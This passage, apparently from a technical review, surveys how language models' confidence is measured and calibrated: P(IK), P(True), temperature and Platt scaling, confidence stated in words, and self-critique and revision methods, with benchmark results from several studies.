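Showing the model more of its own attempts also helped. The researchers sampled five answers to a question, listed all five in the prompt and asked the model whether one of them was right. If the question was who the third president of the United States was, the model might see the list James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson, George Washington and have to judge James Monroe. The list lets the model compare Monroe with other answers and shows that Jefferson came up twice. Performance improved significantly on trivia, LAMBADA and arithmetic, where answers are short. It improved less on GSM8k and HumanEval,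 perhaps because long solutions rarely match word for word and are harder to compare.

Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge samples from models of every other size. Larger models were better judges, including of their own samples, but samples from smaller models were easier for every model to judge. They suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its boundary between what it accepts and rejects, or that it may be overconfident about them. Smaller models may also make cruder mistakes, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

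### Predicting success before answering

A model has to be trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and graded them. They then added an extra output to the model and trained the whole model to predict the share of correct answers from the question alone. If 20 of the 30 answers were correct, the target was two thirds.

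On new trivia questions, P(IK) separated those the 52B model got right more than half the time from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. On tasks it had not trained on, the AUROC was 0.928 for arithmetic, 0.687 for writing Python functions, 0.624 for GSM8k and 0.606 for LAMBADA. The probabilities transferred even less well. On LAMBADA they were consistently far too low, with a Brier score of 0.431, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

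Training on all of these tasks except GSM8k raised the AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853. It also raised the AUROC on GSM8k to 0.752, so some of the ability carried over to a task the model had not trained on. However, the predictions on GSM8k went from mostly too low to too high.

P(IK) also depends on what is in the prompt. The 52B model's estimated chance of naming the state whose rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013 rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, even though the training had used questions without accompanying text.

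P(IK) may mostly reflect how hard a question is for models in general. To test this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two 12B models with different pretraining data on questions that only one of them answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it got right and 0.408 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions only it got right and 0.409 on those only A got right. The predictions therefore reflect some knowledge of the model itself, but this accounts for a difference of only about six percentage points.

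### Rescaling an overconfident score

Scores on the wrong scale are often easy to repair. In temperature rescaling, the software divides the difference between the logits by a constant $T$ before turning it into a probability:

$$P_T(\text{True}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_T-z_F)/T}}$$

Dividing the logit difference by a temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. At $T = 2.5$, a difference of 5 gives a score of 0.881, compared with 0.993 without rescaling, and a difference of 1 gives 0.599, compared with 0.731. The researcher picks the value of $T$ that best fits a set of graded answers.

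Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities of an assistant they had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback were badly miscalibrated. They attributed this to reinforcement learning concentrating probability on whatever earns the most reward. Adjusting the probabilities with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three sets of questions. This is encouraging, but they didn't test P(True) on the assistant's own answers.

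Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of the answers. If one answer has a larger difference between its logits than another, it still does after both are divided by 2.5, so the AUROC stays the same. In *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, Voss (2026) rescaled the confidence that Llama-3.3-70B stated in words when answering questions about tables. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.315 to 0.148, and Platt scaling, which adds an offset as well as a scaling factor, cut it to 0.029. The AUROC was 0.518 throughout, so even after Platt scaling, when the confidence was well calibrated, it barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

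Temperature scaling also can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Suppose a model gives every answer a P(True) above 0.5, but only 28% of its answers are right. The average score stays above 0.5, and the ECE above 0.22, however large $T$ is. Platt scaling can fix this because it adds an offset, which can move scores below 0.5.

The ranking guarantee holds only for two options. With three or more, the probability of the top option depends on several differences at once, so rescaling can change which of two questions gets the higher confidence. When Phalod applied a temperature to Qwen-1.5B's probabilities over multiple-choice options, the AUROC fell from 0.557 to 0.545.

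### P(True) against answer likelihood

P(True) requires a second pass, so it is worth using only if it outperforms likelihood. Phalod tested this with five open models of up to 8 billion parameters on ARC-Challenge and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod scored the text of each multiple-choice option by its log-likelihood and took the highest-scoring option as the answer, rather than having the models write answers. A softmax over the options gave the confidence. One version of this baseline, LL-AVG, uses the average log-probability per token, and the other, LL-SUM, uses the unnormalised total. Phalod computed P(True) for the answer that LL-AVG selected.

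The AUROC of each signal was as follows:

| Model | ARC: LL-AVG | ARC: P(True) | ARC: LL-SUM | TruthfulQA: LL-AVG | TruthfulQA: P(True) | TruthfulQA: LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
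| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

P(True) does much better than LL-AVG on ARC for three of the models. On TruthfulQA, it does slightly better for Qwen-7B but much worse for TinyLlama, whose wrong answers tend to get higher scores than its right ones. Prompt wording also matters more on TruthfulQA, where framing the task as auditing an answer raised Qwen-1.5B from 0.548 to 0.620.

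LL-AVG is a weak baseline, though, and the reason may be partly arithmetical. If two options of ten tokens each have total log-probabilities of −10 and −15, the softmax of the totals gives the more likely option 0.993, while the softmax of the averages gives it 0.62. For options of equal length, averaging is the same as setting the softmax temperature to the number of tokens, so questions with long options get low confidence whether or not the model knows the answer.

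LL-SUM doesn't have this disadvantage, and it beats P(True) on TruthfulQA for all five models. In the abstention results on ARC, P(True) also leads LL-SUM by much less than it leads LL-AVG. With the error rate capped at 10%, Qwen-7B answers 46.3% of the questions with P(True), 33.4% with LL-SUM and 0.9% with LL-AVG. On TruthfulQA, it answers 0.3% with P(True) and 11.8% with LL-SUM. The comparison is imperfect because LL-SUM sometimes selects a different answer and Phalod grades it on its own selections.

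Even where P(True) ranks answers best, its value isn't a trustworthy probability. For Qwen-7B on ARC, P(True) had an expected calibration error of 0.239, worse than LL-AVG's 0.166.

Phalod suggests that a model may notice shaky reasoning but not a fluent falsehood, and warns that the two benchmarks differ in other ways too. The study is also limited by its small and now old models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, is a reasoning model that had no chance to reason here, and it got only 27.8% of the ARC questions right, so its results are weak evidence of how it would judge answers in normal use. Phalod worked alone and tried only two wordings of the verification prompt. Multiple choice makes likelihood look like a better signal than it otherwise would, because the listed options leave a correct answer with only one phrasing.

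### Larger models and free-text answers

Voss tried P(True) on larger models, most of them released in 2024, using questions about the contents of tables. On TableBench, the harder of two benchmarks, the AUROC was 0.768 for GPT-4o, 0.699 for GPT-4o-mini, about 0.62 for Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.423 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On the easier one, the three models tested had AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61. The description of the method doesn't make clear whether the confidence scores behind these results came from token probabilities or from a number that the model wrote.

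Kapikiran and colleagues do read token probabilities, and they let the models answer in free text. They used TruthfulQA, the academic questions of MMLU and the medical entrance-exam questions of MedMCQA. Each cell gives the AUROC of P(True), followed by that of the length-normalised likelihood:

| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.708 / 0.527 | 0.622 / 0.592 | 0.639 / 0.670 |
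| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.509 / 0.692 | 0.506 / 0.647 | 0.500 / 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.731 / 0.635 | 0.663 / 0.603 | 0.675 / 0.693 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.712 / 0.614 | 0.668 / 0.572 | 0.669 / 0.696 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 0.572 / 0.565 | 0.669 / 0.631 | 0.652 / 0.696 |

For four of the five models, P(True) scores higher than the likelihood method on TruthfulQA and MMLU and slightly lower on MedMCQA. P(True) did poorly on TruthfulQA in Phalod's tests, so the benchmark alone is a poor guide to whether a self-check will help. The two studies also differ in answer format, models and form of baseline. The two scores in each cell apply to different answers, because P(True) scored a single answer while the likelihood method used the most likely of four samples.

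Size didn't help either. The 3B model matched or beat GPT-4.1 on two of the three sets, while Kadavath and colleagues had found steady improvement with size. These results are compatible because Kadavath and colleagues' 2022 models shared one design and training recipe, while the 2026 comparison mixes families with very different post-training. More capable models also make subtler errors, which are harder to find. Neither Voss nor Kapikiran and colleagues tested a flagship model from 2026, so how well P(True) works on those is still unknown.

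Two features of the later study may also have lowered the P(True) figures. The study prompted models to judge whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", so they could reasonably say "No" to a correct but unhelpful one. And GPT-OSS-120B graded all the answers, including its own.

GPT-OSS-120B is the exception, with a P(True) no better than chance on any of the three sets, although its likelihoods were informative. Like DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, it is a reasoning model, and a verdict read from the next token may come before the reasoning such a model normally relies on. That can't be the whole explanation. When Kapikiran and colleagues used the same prompt to score four sampled answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the AUROC for GPT-OSS-120B rose to between 0.57 and 0.65.

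## Confidence stated in words compared with token probabilities

When a model states its confidence as a number or a phrase, people can read it without access to the model's token probabilities. Stated confidence also avoids the problem that an answer's likelihood depends on its wording, which is one reason Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained a model to state its confidence.

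### A number that is also text

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses $\pi(c \mid x, r, a)$ for the probability that a model writes confidence $c$ after question $x$, reasoning $r$ and answer $a$. The stated confidence can depend on anything in the earlier text and on the habits of the people who wrote the model's training data. A model might write "90%" because its reasoning went smoothly, or because "90%" often follows the word "Confidence" in that data.

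Lin and colleagues found that GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, tended to copy the most recent worked example when they put the same few examples in front of every question. After they trained it to state percentages, it seemed to write a figure such as "96%" only if that exact figure had appeared in the training data.

It's hard to tell from a single reply why a model states a particular level of confidence. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, asked a reasoning model in what year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. The model recalled that the two were contemporaries in the early 1960s, called 1961 the most plausible year and gave a confidence of 75%. The correct answer was 1969. The 75% may reflect real doubt about a guess based on biography, or it may just be the kind of number that usually goes with "most plausible".

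### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks for an answer and a percentage together. A verbal scale replaces the percentage with words. Lin and colleagues gave each of five words an interval 20 points wide and used its midpoint as the probability, so the middle word counted as 50%. The words didn't need to describe a level of confidence, since GPT-3 did very slightly better when trained with names such as "john" and "sam" in place of "lowest" and "low".

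*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared several more elaborate prompts. A chain-of-thought prompt has the model reason before it gives its answer and confidence. A multi-step prompt asks for a confidence in each step, and the overall confidence is their product, so ten steps at 95% each give 60%. Self-probing shows the model its finished answer in a new chat and asks how likely it is to be correct, on the theory that people spot other people's errors more easily than their own. Top-K prompting asks for several guesses with a probability for each, such as 60% for Jefferson, 25% for Monroe and 10% for Madison. Having to list alternatives should make the model leave some probability for them.

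A researcher can also run the prompt several times and combine the results. The simplest combination is the share of runs that agree with the answer. Xiong and colleagues also weight each run by its stated confidence $c_i$:

$$C(y) = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[\hat y_i = y]\, c_i}{\sum_i c_i}$$

If a model answers Jefferson with 90% confidence in two runs and Monroe with 60% confidence in a third, Jefferson scores 0.67 when the runs count equally and 0.75 when they are weighted by stated confidence. The runs can differ by chance, or the researcher can paraphrase the question or add a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ...". A model that keeps its answer despite the hint counts as more confident.

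One can ignore the numbers in top-K lists and use only the order of the guesses, which makes sense if the model is better at ranking its guesses than at assigning them probabilities. Xiong and colleagues assume that guess $u$ comes before guess $v$ with probability $P(u)/(P(u)+P(v))$, and they find the values of $P$ that best fit all the lists. If Jefferson comes ahead of Monroe in three quarters of the lists that mention either of them, the fitted probability for Jefferson is three times that for Monroe.

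Lin and colleagues combined stated confidence with token probabilities. They took the five most probable tokens at the point where the model writes its confidence and averaged the numbers, weighting each by its probability. If the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "90", 0.3 to "80" and 0.2 to "50", it is most likely to write 90, but the average is 79. The average reflects some of the doubt that the written number omits, but calculating it requires the token probabilities that stated confidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

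### Teaching GPT-3 to state its confidence

Lin and colleagues ran the first comparison of stated and token-based confidence on the same answers, using the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and 21 kinds of arithmetic task. They fine-tuned the model on about 10,000 of its own answers to addition and subtraction questions. The target confidence was GPT-3's success rate on questions of that type, so if it got 40% of them right, every answer of that type had the label 40%. They then tested it on multiplication and division, and on questions with many correct answers, such as naming any prime number below 100. These are the Brier scores, where lower is better:

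| Source of the confidence | Many correct answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, fine-tuned | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| P(True), fine-tuned | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Answer likelihood, no training | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did much better than the two token-based scores on questions with many correct answers. On multiplication and division, both token-based scores beat it, and it did no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

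Answer likelihood is at a disadvantage on the first set, because a model that knows many primes has to divide its probability among them. P(True) doesn't have this problem, but it was also far too low there. Lin and colleagues think it overfitted to the training questions, on which GPT-3's median accuracy was only 21%, compared with 65% on the questions with many answers. P(True) was also trained on whether each individual answer was right, while stated confidence was trained on success rates, so the table compares training methods as much as ways of reading confidence.

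GPT-3 could also have learned a shortcut, such as stating a low confidence whenever the numbers are large. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On multiplication and division, the simple model had a Brier score of 0.177, against 0.127 for GPT-3's stated confidence. On questions with many correct answers, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.297 for the simple model and 0.290 for GPT-3. The GPT-3 scores in this comparison differ from those in the main results. The evidence against a shortcut therefore comes mostly from the multiplication and division questions.

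With 50 worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the fine-tuned model, which is some further evidence that it already had information about its own accuracy. But the confidence targets trained it to recognise hard types of question, not to distinguish right from wrong answers to questions of the same type.

### What preference training changed

GPT-3 was a base model, while the chat assistants that followed had gone through preference training. In 2023 tests of three of these assistants, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated confidence was typically better calibrated than the probabilities the models assigned to their answers on trivia, science questions and TruthfulQA. The expected calibration error (ECE) was often about half as large for stated confidence as for those probabilities.

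The likely reason is that preference training distorts token probabilities. Pretraining uses a proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets its best expected score when its probability for each token matches how often that token follows. Mei and colleagues note that the objectives used in reinforcement learning are not proper scoring rules. If raters prefer "Jefferson" to "Monroe", the model maximizes its reward by answering "Jefferson" every time, so its probability for "Jefferson" can rise from 70% towards 100% without the model having learned anything about presidents. Stated confidence can avoid this distortion, because the model can answer "Jefferson" every time and still write "70%" after it.

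This explains how token probabilities got worse, but it doesn't show that the written numbers are informative. A model can get a low expected calibration error (ECE) just by usually writing numbers close to its overall accuracy.

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 on eight sets of questions, including arithmetic, common sense, law and business ethics. The models mostly stated confidences between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5. They suggest that the models may be imitating how people talk about confidence. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was far below the stated confidence at nearly every level.

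The more elaborate prompts reduced the ECE, sometimes by a lot, but they helped more capable models less. Separating right answers from wrong ones was harder, and sampling several answers helped with this more than rewording the prompt did. Xiong and colleagues also compared stated confidence with methods that use a model's internal information, such as token probabilities. The AUROC was 0.522 for stated confidence and 0.605 for the internal methods. The gap is narrow, as they note, mainly because both scores are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

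These findings are compatible with the success of stated confidence on trivia, because a model that writes "90%" after almost every answer looks well calibrated on questions it usually gets right and very overconfident on harder ones.

Using so few values also limits discrimination. Suppose a model only ever writes 90% or 95%, and writes 95% for 70% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. A random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one 35% of the time and ties with it 50% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.60. Someone who wants to withhold doubtful answers can only withhold every answer marked 90%.

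### Reasoning models

Mei and colleagues studied the same question in reasoning models released between December 2024 and February 2025 (o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking). They used five sets of questions, ranging from the fairly easy ARC-Challenge to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen because GPT-4 had got them wrong at least once. The models were generally overconfident. On the harder sets, their stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers, and still came in multiples of 5.

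One GPQA question asks for the products of two chemical reactions, and the benchmark's answer is D. Claude chose A with 90% confidence, DeepSeek R1 chose A with 95%, and o3-mini chose C with 95%.

Calibration depended heavily on accuracy. For Gemini, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across the five sets was −1, and it was nearly as strong for o3-mini and DeepSeek. A model that stated nearly the same confidence every time would produce this pattern. If it always wrote 90%, its ECE would be 0.05 at 85% accuracy and 0.55 at 35%. Claude was the best calibrated overall and had a weaker correlation (−0.69), but each model's correlation is based on only five points.

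The prompt mattered less than it had for older models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little difference, presumably because these models reason anyway. Asking for five guesses made Claude less accurate and less well calibrated but lowered the calibration error of the other three models.

Mei and colleagues gave o3-mini and Claude low, medium and high reasoning budgets, and on average the higher budgets improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, where extra reasoning can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose a little and the ECE rose considerably more.

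The study also examined questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning budget. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE is the average confidence in a wrong answer. With longer reasoning, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude, which is a problem for anyone who reads stated confidence as a probability. This doesn't show that longer reasoning made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, because confidence in right answers may have risen just as much. The study reports calibration error but not AUROC, which would measure that separation.

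Newer models, at least small ones, still state high, round confidence figures. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics training problems. All three models mostly stated one of a few high values, whether their answer was correct or incorrect, and fewer than 5% of responses had a confidence below 0.5. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward for calibration, its ECE fell, but its confidence still clustered on a few values and its AUROC did not improve.

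### Two 2026 models on the same questions

The results look much better in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026), which tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions. Each model stated a confidence along with its answer, gave a second confidence in a separate call that showed it the answer, and then answered the question three more times. The paper calls the second confidence P(True), but it is a number the model wrote, not a token probability. Agreement is the share of the three extra answers that matched the original.

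| Model and score | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash, stated with the answer | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.956 |
| DeepSeek Flash, stated in a second call | 0.132 | 0.133 | 0.920 |
| DeepSeek Flash, agreement | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.765 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated with the answer | 0.049 | 0.048 | 0.937 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, stated in a second call | 0.061 | 0.075 | 0.959 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, agreement | 0.148 | 0.144 | 0.790 |

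The confidence stated with the answer is clearly informative. DeepSeek was right 90.9% of the time, so giving every answer that probability would have produced a Brier score of 0.083, about twice the score for the confidence it stated with its answers. The confidence it stated in a second call ranked the answers well but had a worse Brier score than this constant because it was too low, averaging 77.6%.

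These numbers have a large margin of error because DeepSeek made only nine mistakes and Sonnet eight. Each of DeepSeek's mistakes accounts for a ninth of its AUROC, so moving one from the bottom of the confidence ranking to the top would lower the score by 0.11. The differences between the two kinds of stated confidence are much smaller than that. Trivia is also the kind of task where stated confidence did well in 2023, so the high scores may be due as much to the questions as to the newer models.

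Grading mistakes matter a great deal when there are so few errors. Automatic matching marked some correct answers as wrong, including "Hazell" where the reference was "James Hazell". Meyer and colleagues inspected every recorded error, corrected four grades for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet, and dropped one disputed question. Without this check, several correct answers with high confidence would have looked like overconfidence. They checked only the recorded errors, so any wrong answers that the matching accepted would still count as correct.

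In longer texts, stated confidence was less useful for spotting false claims. DeepSeek wrote 100 biographical claims with a confidence for each, and Sonnet compared them with Wikipedia. After manual corrections, 83 were supported, 12 couldn't be decided and 5 were false. Average confidence was 91.9% for the supported claims and 83.0% for the false ones. Readers would probably not suspect a claim marked 83%.

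### Cost, access and wording

Of the confidence scores that work without token probabilities, a stated confidence takes the least compute. Mei and colleagues say the leading closed reasoning models generally don't provide these probabilities.

| Score | Extra computation | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Answer likelihood | None | Yes |
| P(True) | One pass | Yes |
| Confidence stated with the answer | A few tokens | No |
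| Average over confidence tokens | A few tokens | Yes |
| Confidence stated in a second call | One short call | No |
| Agreement between runs | One full answer per run | No |

Averaging stated confidences over several runs takes as much compute as measuring agreement between runs, because each run generates a full answer, which can take thousands of tokens for a reasoning model.

Stated confidence also depends on how the request is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in two ways, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The scores moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8, so the wording alone would have changed how a system using that threshold treated them. The paraphrase raised DeepSeek's AUROC from 0.920 to 0.944,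 while both new prompts lowered Sonnet's. Phalod's tests showed that P(True) depends on its prompt too. Answer likelihood avoids this problem because it doesn't require a question about confidence.

No measure of confidence is the most accurate in every case. The measures' ranking changed during the conversations in *Not One Belief*, and the best-calibrated scores in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests were poor at picking the right response. Choosing between measures therefore calls for testing them on graded answers from the task at hand.

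### When the scores disagree

A model that answers "Jefferson" with a likelihood of 0.99 but states a confidence of 70% isn't necessarily hiding what it believes. The gap might look like a failure of honesty under Lin and colleagues' definition, which says an honest model can communicate everything it represents internally and doesn't misrepresent it.

The gap between stated confidence and token probability has more ordinary explanations. Preference training may have raised the token probability, or the model may have written 70% because the prompt contained that number. The two scores also measure different things, since token probability depends on how the answer is phrased. And if rewording a request changes the stated confidence by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, a gap of that size between the two scores means very little.

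Differences in ranking are more interesting than differences in scale. If stated confidence is always 20 points below P(True), rescaling can remove the difference, and the two contain the same information. If they rank the answers differently, one may contain information the other lacks, or one may just be noisier. Testing a combination of the two on graded answers can distinguish these cases, because if both add information, the combination should predict correctness better than either one alone. Meyer and colleagues averaged stated confidence with agreement between runs. The AUROC rose from 0.956 to 0.973 for DeepSeek and fell from 0.937 to 0.926 for Sonnet, but there were so few errors that neither change was distinguishable from chance.

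Agreement between a model's scores is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same weights produce them all. DeepSeek repeated four of its nine wrong answers in all three extra runs, and Sonnet repeated two of its eight.

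## Asking a model to critique and recheck its answer

When a model checks its answer in writing, it restates what the answer claims, looks for an error and gives a verdict. If the prompt asks for it, the model also writes a new answer. Each step builds on the text from earlier steps, so a mistake at any step can make the check go wrong.

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, answers a math word problem. Christina needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests won't come. She has invited 16 friends and each bag costs 2 dollars, so she will spend 24 dollars. GPT-3.5 counted the absences twice, by subtracting the four friends who wouldn't come and then multiplying the remaining 12 by 0.75, and answered 18 dollars. When the researchers told it to review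 its answer and find problems, it changed the answer to 24 dollars.

The critique that led to this correction misidentified the error. GPT-3.5 wrote that its mistake was saying that Christina needs 0.75 bags per guest, which is what the problem states. It got the right answer because it avoided the double count when it redid the calculation.

The model often finds no errors. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) reports that ChatGPT's feedback on its own mathematics solutions was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. Only 74.8% of its first solutions were right, so it must have approved at least about three quarters of the wrong ones.

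The model can also report an error in a correct answer. In another of Huang and colleagues' examples, Terry eats two yogurts a day and four yogurts cost 5 dollars, so he spends 75 dollars in 30 days. GPT-3.5 calculated this correctly, but when prompted to review its answer, it reported that it had miscalculated the spending. The prompt may have made this more likely, because an instruction to find problems implies that there are some.

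A model can check an answer correctly and still give the wrong verdict. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 expressions that equaled 24. GPT-4 calculated the value correctly for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some expressions after calculating that they equaled 24.

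### When revising helps

Suppose a share $a$ of the first answers are right, and revision repairs a share $r$ of the wrong answers and spoils a share $s$ of the right ones. Accuracy then changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

so revision helps only if $a$ is below $r/(r+s)$. If the model revises only the answers it rejects, $r$ can't exceed the share of wrong answers it rejects, and $s$ can't exceed the share of right answers it rejects.

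If two models correct the same share of their wrong answers and spoil the same share of their right ones, revision can still help the weaker model and hurt the stronger one. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had Google's PaLM 2 revise its own reasoning on a task about keeping track of objects as people swap them. It corrected 43.9% of its wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of its right ones. At those rates, a model that started at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. Any model that started above about 87% would become less accurate. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 solved 95.5% of the school mathematics problems at its first attempt, or about 21 right answers for every wrong one, so it would gain from revision only if it corrected wrong answers at more than about 21 times the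 rate at which it spoiled right ones.

### Solving again and working backwards

A model can also check its answer by solving the problem again, without seeing the first attempt, and comparing the two results. A fresh attempt at the gift-bag problem might give a different answer, 24 dollars, which shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one. With more attempts, the system can take a majority vote, though the model may repeat the same mistake each time.

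Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification*, had models check their answers by working backwards from them. The model samples several candidate answers and rewrites each as a statement, such as "Christina will spend 18 dollars". The software then replaces a number in the problem with X, and the model has to recover X from the statement and the remaining numbers. If Christina spends 18 dollars on 2-dollar bags for 16 guests, she buys 0.5625 bags per guest, which doesn't match the 0.75 in the problem. An answer of 24 dollars gives 0.75. The software hides each number in turn, repeats the test several times and picks the candidate with the most matches.

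Some numbers in a question can't be recovered even from a correct answer. One of Weng and colleagues' examples asks for a worker's weekend pay but also mentions her Friday hours, which don't affect it. For questions without numbers, they ask the model whether the candidate answer is consistent with the facts in the question, which is much closer to an ordinary True/False check.

Checking answers by working backwards raised the accuracy of a 2022 OpenAI model on GSM8k from 60.8% to 65.1%. A plain majority vote reached 78.0%, and adding the backward check to the vote raised that only to 78.3%. Some of the original gain may therefore have come from sampling several candidate answers. An older version of GPT-3 gained almost nothing (13.8% to 13.9%), perhaps because it could rarely solve the reversed problem either.

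### Checking facts without sight of the draft

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that breaks the check into separate questions. Suppose a user asks for politicians born in New York and the model's draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model writes questions to test the draft, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" It answers them, compares the answers with the draft and writes a final list. If it answers "Chicago", it should drop Clinton.

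The method has several versions, which differ in what the model has in its context when it answers the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers in one output, with the draft still in context. In the two-step version, a new prompt contains the questions but not the draft. The factored version puts each question in its own prompt.

Hiding the draft may help because a language model predicts text that fits what came before. A draft that lists Clinton among people born in New York makes "New York" a more likely answer to the question about her birthplace. Without the draft, the model has to answer from what it learned about Clinton in training. A model could copy an error this way from any draft, whoever wrote it, so this effect is separate from whether a model favours its own work.

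Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this with Llama 65B, a base model from Meta, on 56 questions that asked for people of a given profession born in a given city. Precision here is the share of listed names that are right:

| Method | Precision | Right names per list | Wrong names per list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.17 | 0.59 | 2.95 |
| Joint | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.98 |
| Two-step | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
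| Factored | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.79 |

The check removed most of the wrong names, but the final lists also had about a third fewer right ones. Hiding the draft improved precision further, although 56 questions are too few to tell whether the two-step or the factored version is more precise. On 418 factual questions whose answers had several parts, the F1 score rose from 0.39 without a check to 0.46 with the joint version and 0.48 with the factored one. Most of that improvement therefore didn't depend on hiding the draft.

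Asking the model a separate question can't supply a fact it never learned. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data the method may confirm wrong answers, especially in specialised fields such as engineering. Some checks also can't be done with the draft hidden. For example, the model has to read a proof to find the faulty line in it.

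### Revision with and without the answer key

In Self-Refine, a method from Madaan and colleagues, one model gives feedback on its own answer and revises it for up to four rounds. The method produced large gains on tasks that people judge by preference. For example, judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses to its first ones in 74.6% of cases. In mathematics, however, GPT-3.5's accuracy stayed at 64.1% and GPT-4's rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The gain in mathematics exceeded five points when an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, so the main obstacle was the model's failure to detect its own errors.

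The prompts may explain part of the gain on other tasks. One task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. According to Huang and colleagues, the first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones. In their own run with GPT-3.5, revision raised the share of concepts covered from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, the first draft covered 81.8%, and revision lowered this to 75.1%.

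Huang and colleagues also found that earlier reports of successful self-correction in reasoning had relied on the answer key. Two methods from 2023, Reflexion and RCI, stopped revising as soon as the answer matched the key. This is called oracle stopping, and it guarantees that revision never spoils a right answer. Huang and colleagues compared it with revision in which the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They allowed two rounds and used GSM8k, a multiple-choice test of common sense (CommonSenseQA) and questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA):

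| Model and test | First answer | Oracle stopping | No answer key, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8k | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8k | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
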